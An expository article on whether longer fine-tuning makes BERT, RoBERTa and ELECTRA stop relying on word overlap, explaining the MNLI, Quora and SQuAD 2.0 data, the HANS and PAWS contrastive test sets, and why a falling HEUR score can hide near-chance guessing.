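# Longer fine-tuning and shortcut heuristics in language models: what contrastive test sets show

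## Fine-tuning, the three tasks and the word-overlap shortcut

Many tasks in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language, require a program to compare two texts, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another, whether two questions ask the same thing, or whether a paragraph contains the answer to a question. In the late 2010s, it became standard to take a language model with a general grounding in English and train it further on a few hundred thousand labelled examples of the task. Such models score well on ordinary tests, but they often do so by using a shortcut (or heuristic): a surface rule that gives the right answer on most training examples but not in general. The relevant shortcut here is word overlap, the assumption that texts with the same words have the same meaning.

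Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022), in *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, reported that models adopt the word-overlap shortcut early in fine-tuning and stop using it if training continues, although accuracy on ordinary test examples barely changes. If this is right, longer training is a simple remedy for a well-known weakness, since it requires no new data or method.

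### Pretraining and fine-tuning

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with millions of adjustable numbers (its weights), that takes text as input. Pretraining gives the weights their first useful values, using large amounts of text that nobody has labelled for any task. BERT, one of the models in the 2022 experiments, was pretrained to fill in masked words and to classify whether one sentence follows another. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) report in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* that BERT was pretrained on 16 gigabytes of text and that the smaller of its two usual versions has 110 million weights. RoBERTa has the same architecture but was pretrained on about ten times as much text.

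Fine-tuning is further training on one task. The researcher adds a small new layer on top of the pretrained network, with one output for each possible answer, then shows the network labelled examples. For each example, the network produces a probability for every answer. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the correct answer's probability, so it is 0 when that probability is 100% and about 4.6 when it is 1%. The training program averages the loss over a small batch of examples, shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it, and moves on to the next batch. Bandel and colleagues used batches of 32, so one epoch (one pass through the whole training set) on their largest set changes the weights roughly 12,270 times.

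A checkpoint is a copy of the model's weights saved at one point in training. The 2022 comparison uses an early checkpoint, saved after one epoch, and a late checkpoint, saved after six.

Researchers decide when to stop fine-tuning by periodically checking the model's accuracy on a development set, which is labelled data held back from training. These examples come from the same source as the training data, so the check measures in-distribution accuracy. Tu and colleagues note that three to four epochs are typically enough by this measure. Anyone who relies on it alone will stop there and miss any later change in the model's behaviour that doesn't affect development accuracy.

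### Three tasks and their training sets

The first task is natural language inference, and the training set is the Multi-Genre Natural Language Inference corpus (MNLI), which has 392,702 training pairs. Each pair has a premise and a hypothesis, and the model must label it as entailment (if the premise is true, so is the hypothesis), contradiction or neutral (everything else). Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, took their premises from existing texts such as government reports, fiction and telephone transcripts. Crowdworkers then wrote three hypotheses for each premise, one definitely correct, one possibly correct and one definitely incorrect. In one entailment pair from the development set, the premise is "At 8:34, the Boston Center controller received a third transmission from American 11". The worker's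 hypothesis leaves out the time and changes "received" to "got". Small edits like these are an easy way to write a sentence that must be true if the premise is, and they keep nearly all the words of the premise.

The second task is paraphrase detection, using data from the question-and-answer website Quora, where duplicate questions scatter good answers over several pages and make people repeat themselves. The model reads two questions and decides whether they mean the same thing. For example, "Bangkok vs Shanghai?" and "Shanghai vs Bangkok?" are labelled "paraphrase". Sharma, Graesser and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Language Understanding with the Quora Question Pairs Dataset*, counted 404,290 labelled pairs, 36.9% of them duplicates. Bandel and colleagues trained on 363,846 pairs, the training portion of the data as distributed with GLUE. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *GLUE*,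 compiled this benchmark of nine language tasks, which also includes MNLI.

The third task, reading comprehension, uses the Stanford Question Answering Dataset. *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) introduced the original version, in which crowdworkers wrote questions about Wikipedia passages and every answer was a segment of the passage. A model could therefore pick whatever segment looked most related to the question. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) addressed this with SQuAD 2.0, whose training set has 130,319 questions. For 43,498 of them, about a third, the passage gives no answer and the correct response is to abstain. One passage mentions a 1937 treaty against the hunting of certain whales and, right after it, the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. The question "What was the name of the 1937 treaty?" has no answer, but a careless reader might well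 give the Bald Eagle Protection Act.

### Measuring lexical overlap

Bandel and colleagues define the lexical overlap of two texts as the number of unique words that occur in both, divided by the number of unique words in the shorter text. If A and B are the two sets of unique words, then

overlap(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / min(|A|, |B|).

"The doctors visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctors" contain the same four unique words (the, doctors, visited, lawyer), so their overlap is 4/4, or 100%. Yet neither sentence implies the other, because doctors can visit a lawyer who never visits them. The measure doesn't capture this difference because it compares sets of words, which have no order. A representation called a bag of words also ignores order but keeps each word's frequency.

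The Boston Center pair scores 10/11, about 91%, because "got" is the only hypothesis word missing from the premise. An example with low overlap is the MNLI pair of the premise "I am a lacto-vegetarian" and a neutral hypothesis about enjoying cheese too much to give up dairy. The two sentences share only the word "I", an overlap of 1/4.

Bandel and colleagues adjust the definition for reading comprehension, because almost any long paragraph contains "the" and "of". They compare dictionary forms instead of the words as written, and they ignore function words and proper names.

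### Why the shortcut works on the training data

On the Quora data, counting the words two questions share helps a program judge whether they are duplicates. Sharma and colleagues trained simple decision-tree models on a few hand-made features and averaged their accuracy. Always answering "not a duplicate" is right 63.1% of the time, and information about question length raises accuracy only to 63.7%. Counts of shared words, both including and excluding very frequent words, raised it to 70.7%. Seven points is a large gain from such a crude cue, but fine-tuned models score well above 70.7%, so they must learn more than word overlap.

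Word overlap is a stronger cue when it is complete. *PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019), which introduced the test set of the same name, found about 1,000 Quora pairs in which both questions have the same bag of words. The shortcut is right on about 80% of these pairs, while only 37% of pairs in the whole collection are duplicates. It fails on a pair like "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York", but Quora has few such pairs.

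MNLI is even more lopsided. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), who introduced the HANS test set in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, looked for MNLI training pairs whose hypothesis uses only words from the premise. Of these, 2,158 support the rule "full overlap means entailment" and 261 contradict it, so the rule is right for 89% of them. They suspect that any inference dataset crowdworkers make this way would show the same imbalance.

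Tu and colleagues use the term "minority examples" for training pairs that contradict the shortcut. They counted these pairs in both sentence-pair tasks and got a higher figure for MNLI. The percentages below are shares of the full training sets.

| Training set | What counts as a minority example | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, count by Tu and colleagues | Non-entailment, all hypothesis words occur in the premise | 727 | 0.19% |
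| MNLI, count by McCoy and colleagues | Contradicts the rule that a premise entails any hypothesis made from its words | 261 | 0.07% |
| Quora, count by Tu and colleagues | Non-paraphrase, identical bags of words | 247 | 0.07% |

The two MNLI criteria sound almost the same, and the gap between 261 and 727 presumably comes from details such as the treatment of punctuation, capital letters or repeated words. Bandel and colleagues, citing McCoy and colleagues, put the share of such examples at less than 0.1%, which fits the count of 261 but not 727. Any claim about how few examples it takes to dislodge the shortcut therefore depends on the definition used. A looser threshold, such as 80% overlap instead of 100%, would produce an even larger group.

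By either count, minority examples are very rare. A model that got every MNLI training pair right except the 727 would have a training accuracy of 99.8%. If minority examples are equally rare in the development set of 9,815 pairs, there are about 18 of them, and getting all 18 wrong would lower accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points. Accuracy on the development set varied by about that much when Tu and colleagues repeated their fine-tuning with different random seeds (a standard deviation of 0.1 to 0.2 points).

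The 727 pairs also add little to the loss. Suppose the model gives the correct label a probability of only 1% on each of them. Each pair then has a loss of 4.6, but spread over the whole training set they add less than 0.01 to the average. By comparison, a model that gave the correct label a probability of 90% on every pair in the training set would have an average loss of about 0.11. McCoy and colleagues conclude that the loss does little to make a model learn anything better than a heuristic that usually works. But the contribution from these pairs remains for as long as the model gets them wrong, so it becomes a larger share of the total as the loss on the other pairs falls.

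Labelling errors weaken the signal from the minority examples, because a correct label that contradicts a useful rule is hard to distinguish from a mistake during training. Only the development and test pairs in MNLI were labelled a second time, and Williams and colleagues report that the majority label differed from the original writer's in 5.6% of cases. If the training pairs have the same error rate, about 22,000 of them carry a label that most readers would reject, or thirty for every minority example on the higher count.

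SQuAD 2.0 probably favours the shortcut less than the other two datasets do. Rajpurkar and colleagues knew that simple rules based on word overlap might separate answerable from unanswerable questions, so they told crowdworkers to refer to things in the paragraph even when the question had no answer. In a sample of 100 unanswerable questions from the development set, half depended on a negation, an antonym or a swapped name, number or date. In one passage, for instance, the extinction of the dinosaurs allowed the rainforest to spread, and the question asks whose extinction led to the rainforest's decline. Such changes leave many of the words in place, so unanswerable questions with high overlap are unlikely to be as rare in SQuAD 2.0 as minority examples are in the other two datasets. Tu and colleagues did not study reading comprehension, however, and give no count to compare.

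### Two different outcomes of further training

The claim about longer fine-tuning raises two questions. The first is whether further training on the same data makes a model stop relying on word overlap, and the second is whether the model then judges by meaning. A model could stop relying on overlap and still not judge by meaning.

A model can learn from the minority examples to rely on overlap a little less without understanding any more than before. Of the 261 pairs that McCoy and colleagues found, 133 have a negation in the premise and none in the hypothesis, like "I don't care" followed by "I care". A model can get all of these right by adding a second surface rule, which is to answer "contradiction" whenever a negation disappears. Other pairs are harder to get right with a surface rule. "A subcategory of accuracy is consistency" does not entail "Accuracy is a subcategory of consistency",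 and a model has to distinguish which noun is the subcategory of which to get this right. There are few such pairs, and McCoy and colleagues thought they were probably too rare to steer a model away from the shortcut.

As an extreme case, suppose that after long training a model guesses whenever two texts share all their words. It would be right half the time, whether overlap points to the correct answer or the wrong one. Neither overlap nor meaning would affect its answers on these pairs. A model that had learned to compare meanings would be right on both kinds of pair, even for sentence structures where the training set contains no counterexamples to the shortcut.

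## How HANS and PAWS separate word overlap from meaning

Researchers use contrastive test sets to find out whether a model judges by word overlap or by meaning. The examples in such a set share a surface cue but differ in the correct answer. HANS (for natural language inference) and PAWS (for paraphrase detection) both consist of sentence pairs with very high word overlap. Judging by overlap gives the right answer on some pairs, called consistent examples, and the wrong answer on the rest, called inconsistent examples. In the experiments on longer fine-tuning, researchers train models on MNLI or Quora as usual and use HANS or PAWS only for testing.

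### How HANS works

McCoy and colleagues designed HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) around three rules that a model might use instead of inference. The last two columns show how many MNLI training pairs support and contradict each rule.

| Heuristic | What the premise supposedly entails | A case where this is wrong | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | Any hypothesis made from its words | "The doctor was paid by the actor" → "The doctor paid the actor" | 2,158 | 261 |
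| Subsequence | Any unbroken stretch of its words | "The doctor near the actor danced" → "The actor danced" | 1,274 | 72 |
| Constituent | Any complete phrase or clause in its grammatical structure | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" → "The artist slept" | 1,004 | 58 |

The rules are nested, because every constituent of the premise is an unbroken stretch of its words, and every such stretch uses only words from the premise. On MNLI, the two narrower rules are each correct about 95% of the time, more often than lexical overlap.

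For each heuristic, McCoy and colleagues wrote five sentence templates on which the rule is right and five on which it is wrong. One of the templates on which it is wrong has the premise "The N1 were V by the N2" and the hypothesis "The N1 V the N2", where N stands for a noun and V for a verb. A program filled each template in 1,000 different ways, which produced 30,000 pairs, 10,000 for each heuristic. Half of the pairs are entailments. In the lexical overlap part, no hypothesis is a subsequence or constituent of its premise, so the narrower rules can't cause a model's errors there.

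McCoy and colleagues took two precautions to rule out other explanations for a model's answers. First, they chose nouns and verbs that make plausible sentences in any combination. Otherwise, a model could reject "The book read the student" just because books don't read. Second, they chose verbs that occur at least 50 times in MNLI in each construction they needed, because some templates depend on how a particular verb behaves. For example, "The doctor believed the lawyer saw the officer" does not entail "The doctor believed the lawyer", but a model can only learn this if it has seen "believed" followed by a whole clause.

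Models trained on MNLI choose among three labels, while HANS has only entailment and non-entailment. For many HANS pairs, the line between neutral and contradiction is unclear. For example, "The actor was helped by the judge" is neutral toward "The actor helped the judge", because each may have helped the other. But the premise suggests that the actor didn't help, so an MNLI worker could reasonably have labeled the pair a contradiction. McCoy and colleagues take the model's most probable label and count both neutral and contradiction as non-entailment. The results changed little when they instead added the two probabilities or merged the two labels in the training data.

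### The first results on HANS

McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MNLI. Decomposable Attention ignores word order, ESIM reads sentences in order, and SPINN works from a grammatical parse. BERT, the fourth, was the only one with pretraining. Accuracy on MNLI ranged from 67.0% (SPINN) to 84.1% (BERT).

Every model labeled at least 93% of the HANS entailment pairs correctly for each heuristic. Random guessing would score 50% on the non-entailment pairs, but the Decomposable Attention model and ESIM scored below 4% for each heuristic. SPINN reached 10% on the constituent pairs, where a parse should help most. BERT scored 16% on lexical overlap, 4% on subsequence and 16% on constituent pairs.

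Bandel and colleagues use only the lexical overlap part of HANS. BERT's scores on its ten templates in the 2019 experiment were very uneven.

| Construction | Entailment (consistent) | BERT | Non-entailment (inconsistent) | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrase | "The tourists by the actor called the authors" → "The tourists called the authors" | 100% | "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors" → "The doctors saw the manager" | 25% |
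| Relative clause | "The actors that danced encouraged the author" → "The actors encouraged the author" | 99% | "The actors called the banker who the tourists saw" → "The banker called the tourists" | 18% |
| Conjunction | "The secretaries saw the scientists and the actors" → "The secretaries saw the actors" | 77% | "The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists" → "The presidents saw the tourists" | 39% |
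| Passive | "The authors were supported by the tourists" → "The tourists supported the authors" | 100% | "The senators were helped by the managers" → "The senators helped the managers" | 0% |
| Relative clause turned into a sentence | "The athlete who the judges saw called the manager" → "The judges saw the athlete" | 98% | (no matching template) | |
| Subject and object swapped | (no matching template) | | "The senators mentioned the artist" → "The artist mentioned the senators" | 0% |

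The 0% accuracy on swapped subjects and objects is surprising because BERT does well on other tests that require telling a subject from an object. McCoy and colleagues conclude that BERT most likely had this information, but that training on MNLI did too little to teach it to use the information for inference.

People find HANS harder than MNLI, but they don't make the same errors as the models. The 95 crowdworkers who passed an attention check were right on 75% of entailments and 77% of non-entailments. Three linguists who didn't know the dataset averaged 97% accuracy.

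### How PAWS works

PAWS stands for Paraphrase Adversaries from Word Scrambling. Zhang and colleagues started from real sentences, taken from Quora and Wikipedia, and generated a partner for each by swapping words:

1. One program labels each word with its part of speech, and another marks the names of people, places and organisations. The sequence of labels serves as a template for the new sentence.
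2. A search program refills the template from left to right with the words of the original sentence, each in a slot with a matching label. In "flights from New York to Florida", the two place names can trade places, but neither can replace "flights". Since the program uses every word exactly once, both sentences have the same bag of words.
3. A language model scores the candidates for fluency. Zhang and colleagues take the best candidate that differs from the original, and keep it only if its log-likelihood is at most 3.0 lower than the original's.

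Only about 3% of candidates passed. Swapping words also produces many pairs that just reorder a list, such as "A and B" and "B and A". Zhang and colleagues removed 99% of these.

Annotators then checked the remaining 16,280 Quora pairs. They saw each generated sentence without its source and accepted 10,699, corrected 3,626 and rejected 1,955. Five raters then judged whether the two sentences in each remaining pair were paraphrases. Zhang and colleagues kept a pair only if at least four of the five agreed, which left 12,665. For example, they dropped a pair in which one question asks why 20th-century music is so different from 21st-century music and the other asks the reverse, because the raters split three to two.

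Swapping words usually changes a sentence's meaning, so it yields too few paraphrases. Zhang and colleagues made more by back-translation, machine-translating sentences into German and back into English. This usually keeps the meaning but changes the word order or replaces a word or two. They kept only results with a high word overlap, and raters judged 94.9% of the selected pairs to be paraphrases. They used back-translation only for the Wikipedia sentences, partly because their translation systems handled Quora questions poorly. Bandel and colleagues test on the Quora part, so their PAWS pairs all come from word swapping.

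The Quora part of PAWS has 11,988 training pairs and 677 test pairs. Zhang and colleagues report that 31.3% of the pairs in both sets combined are paraphrases. The best model Bandel and colleagues tested on PAWS, the large version of the pretrained network ELECTRA, was right on 93.7% of paraphrases, 42.0% of non-paraphrases and 56.6% of all pairs. These results imply that 28.2% of the test pairs, or 191 of the 677, are paraphrases.

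This imbalance makes overall accuracy on PAWS hard to interpret. A model that always answers "paraphrase" scores 28.2%, and one that always answers "not a paraphrase" scores 71.8%, well above ELECTRA's 56.6%. Zhang and colleagues trained six models on Quora, and all scored below 40% on the PAWS test pairs. Their bag-of-words model got 29.0%, about what a model relying only on word overlap would get. BERT got 33.5%, compared with 90.5% on ordinary Quora pairs. If BERT recognised nearly all the paraphrases, it was right on only about 7% of the non-paraphrases.

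### The HEUR score and balanced accuracy

Bandel and colleagues summarise a model's reliance on the shortcut in one number, the HEUR score. It is the accuracy on consistent examples minus the accuracy on inconsistent examples, in percentage points:

HEUR = A(consistent) − A(inconsistent).

A high score means the model does much better when overlap points to the right answer. The table gives the score for three invented models. Its last column is balanced accuracy, the mean of the two accuracies, which weights both kinds of example equally even when one is rarer, as in PAWS.

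| Invented model | Consistent | Inconsistent | HEUR | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the shortcut | 100% | 0% | 100 | 50% |
| Flips a coin | 50% | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| Compares meanings, with a few errors | 95% | 95% | 0 | 95% |

HEUR identifies the model that always follows the shortcut, but it gives the coin-flipper and the competent model the same score. Balanced accuracy separates those two, but it gives the coin-flipper the same score as the model that always follows the shortcut. Telling all three apart therefore requires both numbers, which together contain the same information as the two accuracies.

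Crowdworkers on HANS have a HEUR score of −2, which looks perfect, but their balanced accuracy is 76%, well below the linguists' 97%. HEUR can also be strongly negative. A model that picks one of the three MNLI labels at random is right on a third of the entailments in HANS and two thirds of the non-entailments, so its HEUR is −33 and its balanced accuracy is 50%.

HEUR and balanced accuracy can rank methods differently. In *Looking at the Overlooked*, Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar (2022) tested BERT on all of HANS after several treatments meant to reduce the shortcut. With ordinary fine-tuning, BERT was right on 98.5% of entailments and 29.3% of non-entailments (HEUR 69.2, balanced accuracy 63.9%). One treatment combines BERT during training with a weak model meant to pick up the superficial cues, so that BERT is less likely to learn them. This changed the two accuracies to 71.6% and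 62.2%. HEUR fell by 60 points to 9.4, but balanced accuracy rose by only 3 points, because the loss on entailments offset most of the gain on non-entailments. Another treatment adds extra fine-tuning on examples that a simple bag-of-words model failed to learn or later forgot. BERT then scored 91.8% and 55.9%. Its HEUR of 35.9 was much worse than with the first treatment, but its balanced accuracy of about 74% was better.

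*Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual* (2019) describes a similar trade-off. One of its methods improved results on the non-entailments in HANS but made results on the entailments significantly worse. Testing only examples where the shortcut gives the wrong answer would miss this loss. *The Heuristic Core* (2024), for instance, uses only the non-paraphrases in PAWS because the shortcut already gives the right answer on the paraphrases, so a model that always answers "no" would get a perfect score.

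### A general lean towards "yes"

In both test sets, every consistent example has the positive label (entailment or paraphrase) and every inconsistent example has the negative one. The same is true of ALSQA, the reading-comprehension set that Bandel and colleagues built, where the positive label means that the question has an answer. A model that tends to predict the positive label for any reason will therefore do well on the consistent examples and badly on the inconsistent ones.

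Suppose a model compares meanings with 95% accuracy, but outputs "yes" without comparing them on a random 40% of pairs. It is right on 97% of consistent examples and 57% of inconsistent ones, so its HEUR is 40 even though its answers don't depend on overlap. A second model skips the comparison and outputs "yes" only on a random 40% of the pairs that share all their words. Its HANS scores are identical, but on pairs with low overlap the first model still scores 97% and 57%, while the second scores 95% on both labels.

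The same problem affects any study of longer training. If a model becomes more likely to predict "no" as fine-tuning continues, its HEUR score falls even if its use of word overlap hasn't changed.

A model's accuracy on ordinary data limits how strongly it can lean towards "yes" in general. About two thirds of MNLI pairs are non-entailments, so the first invented model would score about 70% there, well below BERT's 84%. But a model could be accurate on MNLI and still lean towards "yes" on sentences unlike its training data, such as the short, repetitive ones in HANS. Ruling this out would require low-overlap pairs in the same style, which neither HANS nor PAWS has.

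Rajaee and colleagues ran a low-overlap comparison on SNLI, MNLI's predecessor, which crowdworkers wrote in much the same way. They fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on MNLI for three epochs, sorted the SNLI pairs by the share of hypothesis words that also occur in the premise, and measured accuracy on each label separately. The gap is accuracy on entailments minus accuracy on non-entailments, so at full overlap it corresponds to HEUR.

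| Share of hypothesis words in the premise | BERT, entailment | BERT, non-entailment | BERT, gap | RoBERTa, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 99.7% | 13.3% | +86.4 | +82.1 |
| 80% to under 100% | 92.9% | 83.0% | +9.9 | +3.2 |
| 60% to under 80% | 85.2% | 86.2% | −1.0 | +7.0 |
| 40% to under 60% | 74.2% | 91.9% | −17.7 | −4.4 |
| 20% to under 40% | 64.5% | 95.1% | −30.6 | −15.3 |
| Above 0% to under 20% | 55.5% | 96.7% | −41.2 | −27.4 |
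| None | 61.6% | 95.2% | −33.6 | −16.4 |

The gap is large and positive at full overlap and negative at low overlap, whereas a general lean towards "yes" would make it positive in every row. At low overlap, both models predict "no" too often, which Rajaee and colleagues call the reverse bias. Their treatments, including fine-tuning for 20 epochs, did little to reduce it.

BERT's gap shrinks from 86 points to 10 when the hypothesis contains about one word that is not in the premise. In one SNLI pair, "Two men in wheelchairs" becomes "Two women in wheelchairs" and the rest of the sentence barely changes. The new word is a clue to where the meaning may differ, which a pair with full overlap lacks. The results fit a rule like "entailment if the hypothesis adds no new words" better than one in which each additional shared word makes entailment a more likely answer.

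Two things weaken the comparison. First, entailments with low overlap are also harder, so part of the negative gap may reflect difficulty rather than bias. For example, a model has to know that "A couple sits in the grass" implies "People are outside". Second, Rajaee and colleagues warn that SNLI has labelling errors, especially in its rare groups, and non-entailments with full overlap are one such group. Some of the apparent errors behind BERT's 13.3% may therefore be annotators' mistakes, but these would have to be extremely common to account for a gap of more than 80 points.

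The tendency to answer "yes" at full overlap also doesn't seem to come from pretraining. Rajaee and colleagues turned inference into a fill-in-the-blank task, which let them test BERT without fine-tuning. It correctly classified 57.5% of entailments and 53.1% of non-entailments in HANS. After fine-tuning on as few as 16 samples, the figures were 73.2% and 34.4%, although they varied widely between runs. With 512 samples, the most used in this experiment, BERT labelled practically every HANS pair an entailment. It still got 61.4% of MNLI pairs right, more than it could have by labelling them all entailments.

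### Templates and real sentences

Templates let researchers see which constructions a model gets wrong, as in the table of BERT's scores, but there are few of them. The inconsistent half of the lexical overlap part has 5,000 pairs but only five sentence types, so a model that goes from 0% to 100% on one type gains 20 points on that half. Models also tend to get pairs from the same template right or wrong together, so the 5,000 pairs are much weaker evidence than 5,000 independent pairs would be.

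With so few types, a model can also do fairly well on HANS without comparing meanings. For example, it could answer yes whenever the hypothesis's words appear in the premise in the same order, even with gaps. Going by the examples in the table of BERT's scores, this rule is right on three of the five entailment templates and wrong on the other two (the passive and the relative clause turned into a sentence). It is right on every non-entailment template except the passive. Its accuracy is therefore 60% on entailment and 80% on non-entailment, which gives a HEUR of −20 and a balanced accuracy of 70%. A balanced accuracy somewhat above 50% on HANS is thus weak evidence of understanding, and scores for the individual templates are more informative.

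McCoy and colleagues found a case where one surface rule replaced another. They trained BERT on MNLI plus extra pairs from most of the HANS templates, but left out the passives that are entailments. BERT got 100% of those passives right when trained on MNLI alone, but 0% when trained with the extra pairs. The extra pairs still included passives that are not entailments, so BERT probably learned to answer "non-entailment" whenever the premise was passive.

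The rule about word order doesn't help on PAWS, because nearly every pair changes the order, whether or not it is labeled a paraphrase. Swapping "study" and "job" in "What should I prefer study or job?" keeps the meaning, but swapping "bad" and "good" in "Can a bad person become good?" changes it. A model has to work out whether the new order changes the meaning of each sentence.

PAWS sentences are also longer and more complex. Tu and colleagues found that the longer sentence in each pair averages 20.7 words in PAWS and 9.2 in HANS. They also trained models on nearly 12,000 examples from each set. All the models quickly reached 100% on held-out HANS pairs but struggled to reach 90% on PAWS, even with all the training examples. A model that improves on HANS but not on PAWS may have learned only a few sentence patterns, and progress on PAWS is harder to explain that way.

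But PAWS is small, and its pairs aren't grouped by construction. It has 191 paraphrases and 486 non-paraphrases, so a HEUR score like the large ELECTRA model's 51.7 has a margin of error of about 5 or 6 points either way from the choice of test pairs alone. The margin can be smaller when comparing two checkpoints of the same model on the same pairs, since a pair that is hard for one is often hard for the other.

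## Results epoch by epoch in inference and paraphrase detection

Tu and colleagues measured the effect of training length two years before Bandel and colleagues published their claim. They followed fine-tuning for 20 epochs but reported only overall accuracy on HANS and PAWS. Bandel and colleagues stopped at six epochs and mainly compared two checkpoints per model, but they tested more models and reported accuracy separately for consistent and inconsistent examples. The separate scores make it possible to distinguish a model that compares meanings from one that has merely stopped answering "yes".

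### Up to 20 epochs

Tu and colleagues fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on MNLI and on the Quora data for 20 epochs, at least five times the usual length. The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, was 0.00002. They did each run with five random seeds and averaged the results.

Tu and colleagues plotted accuracy after every epoch for BERT-base, the smaller of BERT's two usual versions. Accuracy on ordinary development examples from MNLI and Quora levelled off at about the third epoch, while accuracy on HANS and PAWS kept rising until about the tenth. They put the improvement at more than 30%, which is presumably a relative figure. A gain of 30 percentage points would have taken BERT-base from about 50% on HANS to 80%, but they report 62.5%.

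The training data show a similar delay. Tu and colleagues tracked the training loss on MNLI non-entailments in which at least 80% of the hypothesis words occur in the premise, a looser criterion than the full overlap they required when counting 727 minority examples. BERT-base's loss on these pairs fell more slowly than its average loss and took more than 15 epochs to get close to zero. Its accuracy on development pairs of the same kind stopped improving at around epoch 10, compared with about epoch 5 for the whole development set. So between about epochs 5 and 10, BERT-base was still learning something from the rare pairs that generalized to new ones, even though its overall accuracy had stopped improving.

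The loss on the development set rose during this time, even though accuracy stayed about the same. Many researchers take a rising development loss as a sign to stop training, but stopping here would probably have missed part of the gain on HANS.

BERT-base's final scores were 62.5% on HANS and 36.1% on PAWS, compared with 53.8% and 33.5% in earlier work with shorter training. Its accuracy on MNLI and Quora was within half a point of the earlier figures. The 2.6-point gain on PAWS is equivalent to about 18 of the 677 test pairs.

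These final scores are weaker evidence than the curves, for two reasons. First, Tu and colleagues took the checkpoint with the highest development accuracy from each run, so 62.5% is not the accuracy after 20 epochs. Development accuracy hardly changes after the third epoch, so small random differences decide which checkpoint scores highest, and it could come from epoch 4 or epoch 18. Tu and colleagues conclude that development accuracy is a poor guide to when to stop, so their scores may understate what longer training can do. Second, the earlier scores come from other researchers who used different software, which alone can make a large difference. The curves avoid both problems because they compare different epochs of the same run.

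The spread of the HANS score across the five runs is also unclear. One table gives a standard deviation of 3.4 points, and another gives 0.2 for the same result. The larger figure is more believable, because accuracy on two of the three parts of HANS varied by almost 5 points.

Most of the gain on HANS came from the lexical overlap pairs. BERT-base scored 75.8% on lexical overlap, 59.1% on constituent and 52.7% on subsequence pairs. Half the pairs in each part are entailments, so these figures are balanced accuracies. BERT's balanced accuracy in the 2019 experiment by McCoy and colleagues was about 56% on lexical overlap and about 50% on subsequence pairs. Longer training thus seems to have added about 20 points on lexical overlap and almost nothing on subsequence. Tu and colleagues point out that 85% of the 727 minority examples in MNLI are of the lexical overlap type, so the model improved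 most on the type with the most minority examples in its training data.

The rise on PAWS is harder to interpret. Tu and colleagues also trained BERT-base from random weights, without pretraining. It got only 83.0% on Quora, nearly 8 points less than the pretrained model, but 40.6% on PAWS, 4.5 points more. The weaker model is unlikely to be better at handling word order, so it may just have answered "no" more often, which can be enough to raise overall accuracy on PAWS. The same could be true of the pretrained model after longer training.

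### One epoch against six

Bandel and colleagues fine-tuned every model six times with different random seeds. For BERT and RoBERTa, three runs used a peak learning rate of 0.00002 and three used 0.00003, while all ELECTRA runs used 0.00002. They report the median of the six runs at each checkpoint, so a single unusual run has little effect on the results.

The table shows their results on the lexical overlap part of HANS. Each cell gives the result for the early checkpoint, then the late one. BERT-tiny, BERT-mini and BERT-medium are smaller versions of BERT with 4, 11 and 41 million weights.

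| Model | MNLI accuracy | Consistent | Inconsistent | HEUR | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny | 64.0 → 68.6 | 99.9 → 97.6 | 0.2 → 2.7 | 99.7 → 94.9 | 50.1 → 50.2 |
| BERT-mini | 71.8 → 76.0 | 95.1 → 63.7 | 3.8 → 35.3 | 91.3 → 28.4 | 49.5 → 49.5 |
| BERT-medium | 79.0 → 81.0 | 84.6 → 70.8 | 13.4 → 33.7 | 71.2 → 37.1 | 49.0 → 52.3 |
| BERT-base | 83.8 → 84.5 | 97.3 → 62.0 | 3.6 → 43.5 | 93.7 → 18.5 | 50.5 → 52.8 |
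| BERT-large | 84.9 → 85.8 | 91.1 → 82.6 | 27.6 → 68.0 | 63.5 → 14.6 | 59.4 → 75.3 |
| RoBERTa-base | 85.9 → 87.1 | 99.4 → 98.0 | 9.7 → 76.8 | 89.7 → 21.2 | 54.6 → 87.4 |
| RoBERTa-large | 87.8 → 89.3 | 99.8 → 99.6 | 81.4 → 92.4 | 18.4 → 7.2 | 90.6 → 96.0 |

Bandel and colleagues do not report balanced accuracy, so the last column is the mean of their two published medians. This mean only approximates the balanced accuracy of a typical run. A run that predicts "entailment" unusually often does well on consistent examples and badly on inconsistent ones, so the two medians can come from different runs.

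The claim that models abandon the shortcut rests on the HEUR score, which falls for all seven models. BERT-base ends with a slightly lower, and so better, score than RoBERTa-base (18.5 against 21.2). But RoBERTa-base is right on an average of 87.4% of pairs, compared with 52.8% for BERT-base and 50% for guessing.

After one epoch, BERT-base predicted "entailment" for 97% of the entailments and 96% of the non-entailments. After six epochs, it did so for 62% and 57%. It predicted "entailment" much less often, but its prediction still barely depended on the correct answer. BERT-mini after six epochs predicted "entailment" for 64% of entailments and 65% of non-entailments. RoBERTa-base did so for 98% and 23%, so it had learned to tell most of the pairs apart.

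A falling HEUR score therefore reflects real competence on these sentences in RoBERTa-base and BERT-large, but in BERT-base, BERT-mini and BERT-medium it mostly reflects a shift from always predicting "entailment" to answering at close to chance level.

A model may score near chance on average by getting some of the ten templates entirely right and others entirely wrong, rather than by guessing on each pair. Scores for each template at both checkpoints would show whether this happened, but Bandel and colleagues report only the totals.

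BERT-base's gain of 2.3 points in balanced accuracy is too small to be reliable with six runs. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019), accuracy on the same inconsistent examples ranged from 5% to 55% between runs. The gains of 16 points for BERT-large and 33 points for RoBERTa-base are much harder to attribute to chance.

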